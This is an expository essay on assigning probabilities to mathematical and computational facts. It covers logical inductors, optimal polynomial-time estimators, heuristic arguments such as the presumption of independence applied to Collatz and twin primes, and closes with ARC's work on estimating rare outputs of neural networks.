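A logical inductor is a program, so by Turing's theorem it can't settle every question about halting. But suppose a fast program writes out a list of programs, each with an input. If all of them halt, the inductor's day-n price for "the nth program halts" tends to 1 as n grows, however long the programs take to run. If PA proves that none of them halts, the price tends to 0. Both results follow from provability induction. In the first case, PA can prove that each program halts by following its run to the end.

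In the harder case, a program runs forever but PA can't prove it. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "this program halts within f(n) steps" still tends to 0, because PA can refute each of these sentences with a proof that traces the program's first f(n) steps. Antihydra, the six-state machine whose counter behaves like a series of coin tosses, may be an example. If it never halts, a logical inductor will eventually assign, on day n, a probability near 0 to its halting within 3↑ⁿ3 steps, a number far too large to write out in digits even at n = 3.

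These theorems are interesting because the same probabilities have to work for all these lists. A reasoner who always answered "it halts" would be right about every list of halting programs, and one who assumed that every program runs forever until it was seen to stop would be right about the other lists. However, each theorem covers a list of programs of one kind. When a list mixes halting programs with programs that run forever, and no fast method can sort them, these theorems don't determine the individual probabilities.

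Garrabrant and colleagues think their results support a common intuition among computer scientists that halting is often predictable in practice, even though no method always works. They cite Cristian Calude and Michael Stay, who showed in 2008 that, in a certain sense, most programs stop quickly or never. Calude and Stay consider a random N-bit program and fix a computable probability distribution over running times in advance. For any k, they can then calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 2<sup>−k</sup> of ever halting. For k = 20, that is less than one in a million.

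The result depends heavily on the distribution over running times. A computable distribution puts nearly all of its probability below some time that a program can calculate, but the longest running times of N-bit programs grow faster than any computable function. The result is also about random programs, and a program that somebody wrote for a purpose, or chose because it was hard to analyse, may be very different from a typical one.

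When PA can't settle whether a program halts, a logical inductor's price for the sentence saying that it halts converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from a more general property called non-dogmatism: a sentence's limiting price is above 0 unless PA refutes it, and below 1 unless PA proves it. Suppose the price of an unrefuted sentence fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on, collecting an unlimited number of shares without ever spending more than its dollar. Since the sentence is never refuted, each share could still turn out to be worth $1. Such possible gains count as profits, so the trader would exploit the market.

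The limiting probability also has a lower bound of C × 2<sup>−κ</sup>, where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence and C is a fixed positive constant. This bound may be informative for a short sentence about a small machine. But for a sentence that includes a 100,000-bit program with no shorter description, the bound is C × 2<sup>−100,000</sup>, which is compatible with near certainty that the sentence is false.

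### The Collatz rule as a test case

Nobody knows whether the Collatz rule takes every starting number to 1. Let the nth instance be "starting from n, the rule reaches 1". These sentences are easy to write, and if the conjecture is true, PA proves each of them by following the run. Provability induction then applies, even if PA can't prove the conjecture. If PA proves only truths, there are four possibilities.

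| The Collatz conjecture is | Price of the nth instance on day n | Limiting probability of the conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| True, and PA proves it | Tends to 1 | 1 |
| True, but PA can't prove it | Tends to 1 | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| False, and PA refutes it | Doesn't tend to 1 | 0 |
| False, but PA can't refute it | Doesn't tend to 1 | Strictly between 0 and 1 |

The prices in the last two rows can't tend to 1 because a single failure produces infinitely many others. If m never reaches 1, neither do 2m, 4m, 8m and so on, since halving them leads back to m.

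In the first two rows, the result for the nth instance isn't very impressive, because a fast trader can usually just run the rule from n and check. The theorem is more useful for starting numbers that are easy to describe but impossible to write out, such as 3↑ⁿ3. If the conjecture is true, the reasoner must still become confident by about day n that the rule takes 3↑ⁿ3 to 1.

The guarantees about the conjecture itself are much weaker. In the second row the reasoner becomes confident of the nth instance by about day n, but never of the generalisation. Its probability for the conjecture ends up intermediate in both the second and fourth rows, so an intermediate probability doesn't reveal whether the conjecture is true. Goldbach's conjecture is different because any counterexample would give PA a refutation, so the conjecture must be true if PA can't refute it. The Collatz conjecture could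 be false without PA being able to refute it, for example if some number kept climbing forever and PA couldn't prove that it did.

### One program on one day

Suppose somebody wants to know whether a particular program returns 0 on a particular input. If the program halts on that input, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the sentence "this program returns 0" will converge to 0 or 1. But running the program would also give the answer, and even a reasoner with arbitrary beliefs could correct them after the run. A logical inductor's only advantage is that it can be right before the proof arrives, and the theorems guarantee this only for infinite sequences of sentences.

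A sentence about a given program can always be placed in an infinite list of related sentences. For "the program returns 17 on input 32", Garrabrant and colleagues suggest looking at whether it returns 17 on input n, whether it returns n on input 32, and whether its output on n is larger than n. The theorems constrain the inductor's probabilities far enough along each list, but nobody can say whether the 32nd place is far enough. Theorems about the price of the nth sentence on day n give no guarantee for a finite collection, such as the 1,303 six-state machines that were still undecided in the Busy Beaver problem.

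No program can work out in general how long it takes for a theorem's price to get close to 1 and stay there. Suppose a computable function gave, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of 1. We could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a day after the corresponding deadline when the price is further than that margin from 1. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, non-dogmatism keeps its limiting price below 1, so the second search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible. Provability induction can't have a general, computable deadline either, because a list may repeat the same theorem forever.

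Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues set every price to 0 on day 23. Roughly, this works because the changes can affect a trader's winnings by only a finite amount, and a trader that relies on the old prices can have them written into its program. So a price on day one million is not trustworthy merely because it came from a logical inductor.

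The algorithm constructed in "Logical Induction" can be slow to learn a pattern even if nobody sabotages it. It simulates fast traders from a list and sets prices that keep them from exploiting it, but the kth trader on the list can't begin until day k. If the list is in order of program length, a trader whose shortest program has 100 bits may not begin until around day 10<sup>30</sup>. A programmer could move that trader to the front, but would first have to guess which pattern mattered.

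Users also can't direct the algorithm toward one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture or the safety of a particular program. In the comments on Yuan's post, the mathematician Mike Shulman suggested that if this limitation is fundamental, then nobody can tell in advance which mathematical statements are relevant to each other.

### An ideal rather than a tool

Garrabrant and colleagues accept these limitations and say they didn't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer can do this, but the basic idea of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. The researchers hoped logical induction would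 inspire practical methods in the same way.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, report that a logical inductor's limiting beliefs are at least as good as Solomonoff's method at predicting a sequence of observations, up to a constant factor. But logical induction has a weaker guarantee on total error. Solomonoff's predictor sees the answer after each prediction, and its total error has a limit that depends on how complex the truth is. A logical inductor may have to wait an extremely long time for each answer, and the theorems about it provide no comparable limit. Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that how their algorithm updates its beliefs isn't very transparent, so it assigns probabilities without giving reasons that somebody could check.

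In the discussion of Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield asked what gives mathematicians a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture. He thought analogies between areas were a large part of the answer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that a logical inductor does learn from some analogies. If a fast program can write out two lists of sentences whose nth entries are usually both true or both false, the prices will come to reflect this. Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies could be turned into two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed, but added that if mathematicians have some repeatable way of making good guesses, a polynomial-time algorithm could presumably use it to trade, and the market's prices would eventually have to be at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses.

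This last argument seems correct, but it shows only that the market would eventually absorb a good method of guessing that somebody else had found, and it doesn't help anyone find one. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested a more practical experiment that would cover a narrow subject, use only very fast traders, and look for approximately stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent. They left open whether the resulting system would learn to respect logical patterns in practice.

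## What is the best estimate that a fast algorithm can give?

A logical inductor's prices become reliable eventually, but nobody can say when. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, instead fixed a time limit and asked how accurate an algorithm could be within it. Kosoy and Appel (2016) introduce the idea in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* with a bet about a licence plate.

Two friends see a car with the number 7614829, and one offers the other 10 to 1 odds against its being prime. About 1 in 16 numbers of this size is prime, but this one is odd and isn't a multiple of 3 or 5. Excluding even numbers doubles the share of primes, excluding multiples of 3 raises it by a factor of 3/2, and excluding multiples of 5 raises it by a factor of 5/4. This brings the chance to about 24% (Kosoy and Appel round earlier and get 22%). The bet is worth taking because it breaks even at 1/11, or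 about 9%. It would lose, because 7,614,829 = 271 × 28,099, but 24% was a sensible estimate for someone with no time to factor the number.

The 24% describes the whole set of numbers that pass the same quick checks, so Kosoy and Appel define the best estimate for a whole family of questions. They doubt that a claim like "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, because nobody knows how long it would take to settle a bet on it, or whether anyone ever could.

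### The definition

A distributional estimation problem has two parts. One is a function f that gives the correct answer to each question x, such as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The other is a sequence of probability distributions, D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub>, D<sub>3</sub> and so on, where D<sub>k</sub> gives the probability of each question at difficulty level k. Usually k is something like the length of the question.

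An estimator is a program that takes k and x and returns a number in time polynomial in k. Kosoy and Appel judge it by its average squared error. Suppose the answer is "yes" for 30% of a set of questions, and no fast program can distinguish them from the rest. An estimator that always returns 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Any other constant does worse. For example, always returning 0.5 gives 0.25.

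An estimator P is optimal if, for every polynomial-time rival Q,

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

where E is the average over questions drawn from D<sub>k</sub>, and ε(k) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and every other such fraction. The definition has to allow this small margin because a rival can always have the answers to finitely many questions written into its code. Kosoy and Appel also study versions with a larger margin.

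The licence plate example doesn't quite fit this definition. Primality can be tested in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would have to give a long number a probability of being prime that is close to 0 or 1. Kosoy and Appel suggest handling the example with a narrower class of fast algorithms, such as the parallel ones that define NC.

### Errors that no fast test can predict

Optimality is nearly equivalent to a condition on the estimator's mistakes. Imagine an opponent who sees each question and the estimate, and tries to predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. The opponent's program, S, returns a number that is positive for "too high" and negative for "too low". The condition is that for every polynomial-time S whose outputs stay within fixed limits,

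E[(P(k, x) − f(x)) × S(k, x, P(k, x))]

is negligibly close to 0. In other words, no fast test correlates with the estimator's errors.

To see why an optimal estimator P must meet this condition, suppose that some test S with outputs between −1 and 1 has a correlation of c with P's errors. Subtracting c × S from each estimate lowers the average squared error by at least c². If no competing estimator can lower that error by more than ε, then c is at most √ε. This is a weaker bound than ε itself, so when ε is 0.0001, the argument guarantees only that c is at most 0.01. The argument also needs a little extra information about how large a correction to make at each difficulty level.

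The other direction is simpler. Given any rival Q, the opponent can use P − Q as a test. If the test doesn't correlate with P's errors, a line of algebra shows that Q can't be noticeably more accurate than P.

### A bit that is fixed but looks like a coin toss

Cryptography provides an example where the best fast estimate is exactly 1/2. The example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate. Let g be a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs.

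Someone picks two random strings of k bits, x and y, keeps x secret, and publishes g(x) and y. The question is whether x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of places. If x is 10110 and y is 11100, both have a 1 in the first and third places, so the number is even and the answer is 0.

The published strings determine this answer, because only one x gives g(x). Anyone with enough time could find it by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that if g is one-way, no polynomial-time program can guess the answer correctly with a probability noticeably above one half. Cryptographers call a bit like this a hard-core bit.

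An estimator that returns 1/2 for every question has an average squared error of 1/4. If a fast estimator Q achieved 1/4 − δ, then a guesser that outputs 1 with probability Q(x), and 0 otherwise, would be wrong with probability at most √(1/4 − δ), which is no more than 1/2 − δ. This contradicts Goldreich and Levin's theorem unless δ is negligible, so 1/2 is optimal up to a negligible difference.

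The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also depends on x being left out of the question. If the question included x, a fast program could calculate the bit, and the optimal estimate would be 0 or 1.

### Which laws of probability survive

Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimates obey approximate versions of several familiar laws. The simplest is linearity. If P₁ satisfies the condition about fast tests for the function f₁, and P₂ satisfies it for f₂, then P₁ + P₂ satisfies it for f₁ + f₂, because the errors add up. So when two answers can't both be right, the estimate for "one or the other" is the sum of their estimates.

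Multiplying estimates works for questions that are independent in a suitable sense. If two people separately generate a hard-core bit each, the optimal estimate that both bits are 1 is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The proof requires a fast way to generate further examples of one question together with their answers. Anyone can do that easily here by picking a new x and y and computing the bit. Such examples can't help a fast program with the other question, because the program could have generated them itself.

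To estimate a conditional probability, such as the probability that the second bit is 1 given that the first is 1, we can divide the estimate for "both bits are 1" by the estimate for "the first bit is 1", which gives 1/2. We can also keep only the questions where the first bit is 1 and find an optimal estimator for those. The two methods agree as long as the condition isn't too rare.

This holds to some extent even when the condition is false. Suppose a bet pays $10 if a hard-core bit is 1 and nothing otherwise. The estimated payoff is $5 and the estimate for the bit is 1/2, so the estimated payoff given that the bit is 1 is $5 ÷ 1/2 = $10. The estimate is the same for questions where the bit is actually 0. Classical logic gives no single answer for those questions, because a contradiction implies every possible payoff. Kosoy and Appel show that any two optimal conditional estimators will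 nearly agree on such questions, on average, if it is hard enough to detect that the condition is false. As MIRI's *New paper* (2016) explains, one can condition on a falsehood this way only while lacking the computing power to recognise it as false.

Optimal estimates are also well calibrated, given enough extra information. Among all the questions where the estimate is between 70% and 80%, the share with the answer "yes" must lie in that range, give or take √(ε/α), where α is the fraction of all questions that fall in this group. With ε = 0.0001, this margin is 2 percentage points for a group containing a quarter of the questions, and 10 points for one containing a hundredth.

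All these laws hold only on average over many questions, so an estimator can satisfy them and still be badly incoherent about a few questions that rarely come up. This is how it avoids logical omniscience.

### When optimal estimators exist

It is usually hard to prove that a particular estimator is optimal, because this means proving that no fast program can beat it. But Kosoy and Appel have two general results that show when an optimal estimator exists.

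The first uses advice strings, which are extra text given to a program. The advice may depend on the difficulty level and the time available, but not on the particular question. For a time budget of t steps, the advice can be the most accurate program that is at most about log t bits long, and the estimator runs this program on the question. An optimal estimator of this kind exists for every distributional estimation problem. However, there may be no way to find the advice. Kosoy and Appel suggest treating it as the result of a slow calculation done beforehand, but for some problems no program can compute it.

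The second result replaces advice with solved examples. It applies when a fast program can use random bits to generate questions from the right distribution along with their answers, or with estimates of the answers that are correct on average. Kosoy and Appel compare this to an exam, where the examiner knows the answers but the student can't easily find them. The estimator generates some solved questions and tries every short program on them. It then runs the one with the smallest average squared error on the real question. The estimator needs no advice if the examples can be generated without it.

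This is essentially machine learning with all short programs in place of a neural network. It is very impractical in this form. For a budget of a million steps, Kosoy and Appel's construction tries about a million programs on 722 solved yes-or-no questions, which could take nearly 10<sup>15</sup> steps. Even then, it only tries programs of up to 19 bits, slightly more than two letters of ordinary text.

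Both results also use a weaker standard than the original definition. The estimator may do badly with some time budgets as long as it does well with most of them, on a scale where the budgets between 2<sup>10</sup> and 2<sup>100</sup> steps count as much as those between 2<sup>100</sup> and 2<sup>1000</sup>. So the theorems guarantee little about how well the estimator does with any particular budget.

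### A single question has no probability

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. The clearest cases have only one question at each difficulty level, such as "is the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) a 7?" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, either the program that always returns 0 or the program that always returns 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to be nearly as accurate as whichever program is right at every level, so it has to be nearly perfect. If no fast program can predict these digits, no optimal estimator exists.

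Allowing advice also fails to give the natural answer of 10%, because one bit of advice for each n is enough to store the correct answer, which makes the optimal estimate 0 or 1. A logical inductor arrives at 10% if the digits are pseudorandom, because it has to withstand traders whose profits add up over the whole sequence. Kosoy and Appel's definition instead compares programs separately at each level k. For it to give 10%, each level would have to include many digits, for instance by drawing n at random from the numbers between k and 2k.

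This is a version of what philosophers call the reference class problem. A person's estimated chance of living to 80 depends on whether we count her as a woman, a smoker or a resident of Glasgow, and it isn't obvious which group to use. The plate number 7614829 likewise belongs to the seven-digit numbers, the odd numbers and the products of two primes. Kosoy and Appel's theory defines the best estimate for a given distribution, but it doesn't determine which distribution to use.

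They show that the choice often matters less than one might expect. Given enough advice, an optimal estimator remains optimal when the questions come up with different frequencies, provided that a fast program can calculate the new weights. An estimator that is optimal for all seven-digit numbers is therefore also optimal for those ending in 9. The same holds for any reference class that a fast program can recognise, although the permitted error grows as the class gets rarer.

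The choice of questions still matters when it depends on something that is hard to compute. If somebody presents only the questions whose hard-core bit is 1, the best estimate changes from 1/2 to 1, though each question looks the same as before. So the bet on the licence plate was reasonable only if the friend was guessing. If he had memorised a list of composite numbers, 24% would have been far too high.

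Philosophers have given a similar answer for ordinary statistics. *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* argues that using the frequency for the narrowest available class gives the most accurate probabilities, if we know the frequencies exactly. But the narrowest class for a mathematical question contains only that question, and its frequency is the unknown answer. A limit on computation gives a principled reason to use broader classes, which a fast program can identify and whose frequencies it can learn.

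Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that making many predictions at once eases the problem, even though statistics can't settle the probability of a single case. They weren't writing about logical facts, but a theorem by Kosoy and Appel suggests something similar for those. If two estimators both satisfy the condition about fast tests, their average squared difference is negligible. Otherwise their difference would be a fast test that predicts the errors of at least one. But the two could still disagree completely on any one question that rarely comes up.

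The theory gives "the probability of a logical fact" a precise meaning, but only relative to a class of algorithms and a distribution of questions. That seems enough for someone who keeps facing similar problems, such as a codebreaker. It is much less helpful for predicting what one unusual program will do, because the answer depends on which other programs one groups it with. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* reports that researchers who study estimates for a single named computation considered a related condition, requiring errors to average out to zero over a distribution of questions, but rejected it after running into obstacles.

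Kosoy and Appel also mention results, which they left out of the paper, on systems of estimators whose target quantities depend on the estimators themselves. Such systems could model games between players with limited computing power. Kosoy later worked on a broader difficulty, which she described on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent can only work with hypotheses that take less computation than the agent itself, so none of them can be a complete model of a world that contains the agent. Her approach, infra-Bayesianism, lets an agent use incomplete hypotheses, each of which allows a set of probability distributions. The agent then chooses the action with the best worst-case result.

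## Can a computation be estimated by an argument short of proof?

Kosoy and Appel's estimators are optimal only relative to a distribution of questions. But mathematicians often estimate a single quantity from its definition, without proving anything or looking at other examples. One such quantity is the number of steps it takes to get from n to 1 under the Collatz rule, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number N with 3N + 1.

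If N is odd, 3N + 1 is even, and the rule then halves it until it is odd again. Half of all odd numbers allow exactly one halving at this point, a quarter allow two, an eighth allow three and so on, for an average of two. Suppose each new odd number behaves like a fresh random draw. Getting from one odd number to the next then takes three steps on average, and k such stages typically multiply the number by about (3/4)ᵏ. It should take ln n / ln(4/3) stages to get down to 1, which makes

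3 ln n / ln(4/3) ≈ 10.4 ln n

steps. For both 26 and 27, this comes to 34. The true values are 10 and 111.

The formula is much better at averages. For starting numbers up to a million, it predicts an average of about 134 steps, and the true average is about 131. The formula does badly on 27 because that path has 70 halvings for its 41 triplings, about 1.7 per tripling instead of 2. A path shrinks only if it has more than about 1.58 halvings per tripling, so the path from 27 shrinks very slowly. The path from 26 has 8 halvings and only 2 triplings.

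The survey *The 3x+1 Problem* (2021) describes a huge gap between what computer experiments show about the rule and what anyone can prove. For example, Applegate and Lagarias proved in *Lower bounds for the total stopping time of 3X+1 iterates* that infinitely many numbers n take more than 6.14 ln n steps to reach 1. They count a tripling and the halving after it as one step, which lowers the supposed average from 10.4 ln n to 6.95 ln n. With their method, it would take a very large computation to prove even that infinitely many numbers reach this average.

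### How much of the estimate is a theorem

Part of the randomness assumption can be proved. The number of halvings in the first few stages depends only on the last binary digits of the starting number, and in a large range of numbers every combination of those digits is about equally common. *Stochastic Models for the 3x+1 and 5x+1 Problems* (2009) reports that a random model gives some frequencies exactly, such as the share of numbers that fall below half their starting value within k steps.

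Each stage uses up about two binary digits. Tao (2019), in *Almost all orbits of the Collatz map attain almost bounded values*, proves that the random model is accurate for somewhat fewer stages than half the number of digits in N. By then, a typical N has shrunk to about N<sup>0.79</sup>. An older result by Ivan Korec reaches roughly the same point, showing that for any exponent above 0.7924, almost every path falls below N raised to that exponent. After that point no unused digits remain, so justifying the model requires a new idea.

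Korec's result could not simply be applied again to the smaller number, because no one had ruled out that the Collatz rule sends nearly all numbers to the rare exceptions to that result. Tao got around this by finding a family of probability distributions that the rule changes very little. He proved that for any function f that tends to infinity, however slowly, the path of almost every N reaches a value below f(N). For instance, f(N) can be log log log log N.

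"Almost every" has a technical meaning here, in which each number N has a weight of 1/N. A property holds for almost every number if, among the numbers up to x, those with the property have a share of the total weight that tends to 1 as x grows.

The theorem doesn't show that these paths reach 1, or whether any particular number is an exception. According to Tao, replacing f(N) with a fixed constant would probably be almost as hard as proving the whole conjecture, because a positive share of all other paths would probably merge into any single path that never came down. *Generalized Collatz Maps with Almost Bounded Orbits* (2021) extends the result to a family of similar rules, but notes that no computable test can identify every rule of this general kind whose paths all stay bounded.

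### The presumption of independence

The Collatz estimate treats successive odd numbers as unrelated because nobody has noticed a relation that matters. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, want to turn this habit into a precise method. If we have probabilities for A and B but know nothing about how they are related, we should provisionally estimate

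P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B)

and revise the estimate if somebody finds a connection.

The main example is the twin prime conjecture, the unproved claim that infinitely many primes p are followed by a prime p + 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, which grows without limit as N increases. Further observations can change this estimate. For example, if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

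The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. In fact there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. So even an estimate of 100% is open to revision. Christiano and colleagues say that the probability describes uncertainty about chance, but not the possibility that a further argument will overturn the estimate.

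Their treatment of Fermat's last theorem shows both, by estimating the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. If a = 6 and b is at most 6, the sum is one of the 1,296 numbers from 1,297 to 2,592. Six of these have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and one, 2,401 = 7⁴, is a fourth power. If having that form is unrelated to being a fourth power, the chance that one of the six is 2,401 is 6/1,296, or about 0.5%. Combining all values of a gives a 2.8% chance of a solution, an estimate that changes as people notice more about the equation.

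| Consideration | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| None yet | 2.8% |
| There is no solution with a = 6 and b ≤ 6 | 2.3% |
| Dividing a solution by a common factor gives a smaller solution | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are commoner at the low end of the range | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking a modest number of further cases makes the estimate tiny, and there is in fact no solution. For cubes, however, the method initially makes a solution almost certain, though none exists. It fails because it treats possible solutions as unrelated, when every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a certain formula. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the method predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler had conjectured that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988.

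Christiano and colleagues also sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They rightly warn against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments and had no formal test for a bad one.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns "proved", "disproved" or "don't know". A heuristic estimator would take a quantity X and any set of arguments π₁, … , πₙ, and always return a best guess, Ẽ(X, π₁, … , πₙ). With no arguments at all it returns a default. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

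- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so that Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for the same arguments.
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate of X from being negative, whatever other arguments come with it.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X) × Ẽ(Y).

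The fourth and sixth properties are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason to think". Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that has all six.

Linearity rules out some natural estimators, such as one that takes the midpoint of the best proved bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove more than that. The estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B), so its estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the four quantities is 1 and the rest are 0, so linearity requires the estimates to add up to 1.

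A valid argument can make an estimate worse, so requiring every valid argument to improve it would be too strict. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and the default estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the new estimate is further off than the default. Someone who selects valid arguments to mislead can usually succeed, like the troll who reveals only true theorems.

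A logical inductor isn't a substitute for such an estimator. It wouldn't automatically revise its probability when given the argument about twin primes, although it would eventually learn to give more weight to arguments of this type if they kept predicting well. But Christiano and colleagues want to know what makes the arguments good.

### Estimating a circuit gate by gate

Circuits are a simple place to test the idea. One example by Christiano and colleagues takes three random bits and ends by checking whether exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. Treating every gate as independent gives each AND gate a probability of 3/8, so the estimate for the final output is

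(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64

or about 47%. The true figure is 25%. The two AND gates share an input and so usually agree.

An estimator can account for such connections by tracking covariances, where Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] and E stands for the average. Suppose a circuit takes two independent inputs, z₁ and z₂, from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and multiplies z₁ + z₂ by 1 + z₂. If we track only averages, we estimate the average output as 0 × 1 = 0. But both factors contain z₂, so their covariance is the variance of z₂, which is 1. Adding this gives 1, the exact average.

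Larger circuits can have connections among three or more quantities that don't show up in any pair. Cumulants measure these. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, the second-order cumulant of a pair is their covariance, and the third is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

In cumulant propagation, the estimator goes through a circuit gate by gate, computing the cumulants of each new value from those of earlier ones. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and any cumulant not on the list is treated as zero. Tracking every covariance but no higher-order cumulants amounts to treating all the values as jointly normal.

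The method has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and an argument says that Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) are both 0.9 but doesn't mention Cov(X, Z). Taking the missing covariance to be zero gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2

although a square can't have a negative average. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. One can also avoid the problem by tracking all the covariances, at the cost of more computation. But the same trouble arises with higher cumulants, where Christiano and colleagues know of no remedy that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative estimates with 0 would discard the information behind them and, in its simple form, violate linearity.

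In 2024 Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues proposed a further requirement, modelled on the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. An estimator's current estimate should equal its estimate of what its answer will be after it is given more arguments. If it puts the output of the AND-gate circuit at 47%, but estimates that it will revise this to 25% after an argument about the shared input, its estimate should already be 25%. Kosoy and Appel similarly required that no fast test predict an estimator's errors, but their requirement applies on average over many questions. The 2024 requirement makes the estimator estimate its own error on a single question, and it can be hard to establish whether a given estimator meets it.

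### Do coincidences always have reasons?

Heuristic estimators would be of limited use if striking facts were often true for no reason, because there would be no arguments for those facts to give the estimators. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, roughly that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, most mathematicians believe that every digit is equally common in pi, because they see no reason for some digits to be more common than others.

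The center's researchers formulated a precise version in 2023, which Eric Neyman published in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time program V, which takes C and an advice string π, such that:

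- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V return 1; and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

It would be an extraordinary coincidence for a random circuit to have property P. With n = 10, there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If outputs behave randomly, about 1,024 of these inputs will produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that none does is about 10<sup>−445</sup>. When a circuit does have property P, the advice is supposed to identify whatever feature of the circuit is responsible.

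V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks property P, so the advice can fall short of a proof. But the second condition requires V to reject nearly all random circuits, whatever advice it gets. Jacob Hilton, who also works at the center, clarified that ordinary coincidences need no explanation. Ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of coming true, about ten of them should.

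The evidence for the conjecture is thin. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, those generated in one suggested way had property P for very obvious reasons. Large circuits could be different. He also notes that someone could refute the conjecture without producing an unexplained circuit, by showing that every possible V misses one. *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes the conjecture as partly "load-bearing" for the center's wider research agenda, but adds that its researchers hadn't worked on it directly for some time.

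### Rare outputs of neural networks

That agenda is about artificial neural networks. A network is a specified system because all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are available. But people can't usually tell from the weights how often the network will produce a certain output, so they run it on random inputs and count. This method, called Monte Carlo sampling, is nearly useless for rare events. If an output occurs on one input in a billion, a million runs will probably not produce it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate how often a network would behave catastrophically, even if it has never done so in a test, and to train it to do so less.

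In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Hilton compared ways of estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in small language models. Importance sampling looks for inputs that lead to the rare output, samples them more often and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, then extends it to values too extreme to have appeared. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the team has since moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

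The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the new goal. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would take about 10<sup>18</sup> runs to produce one catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

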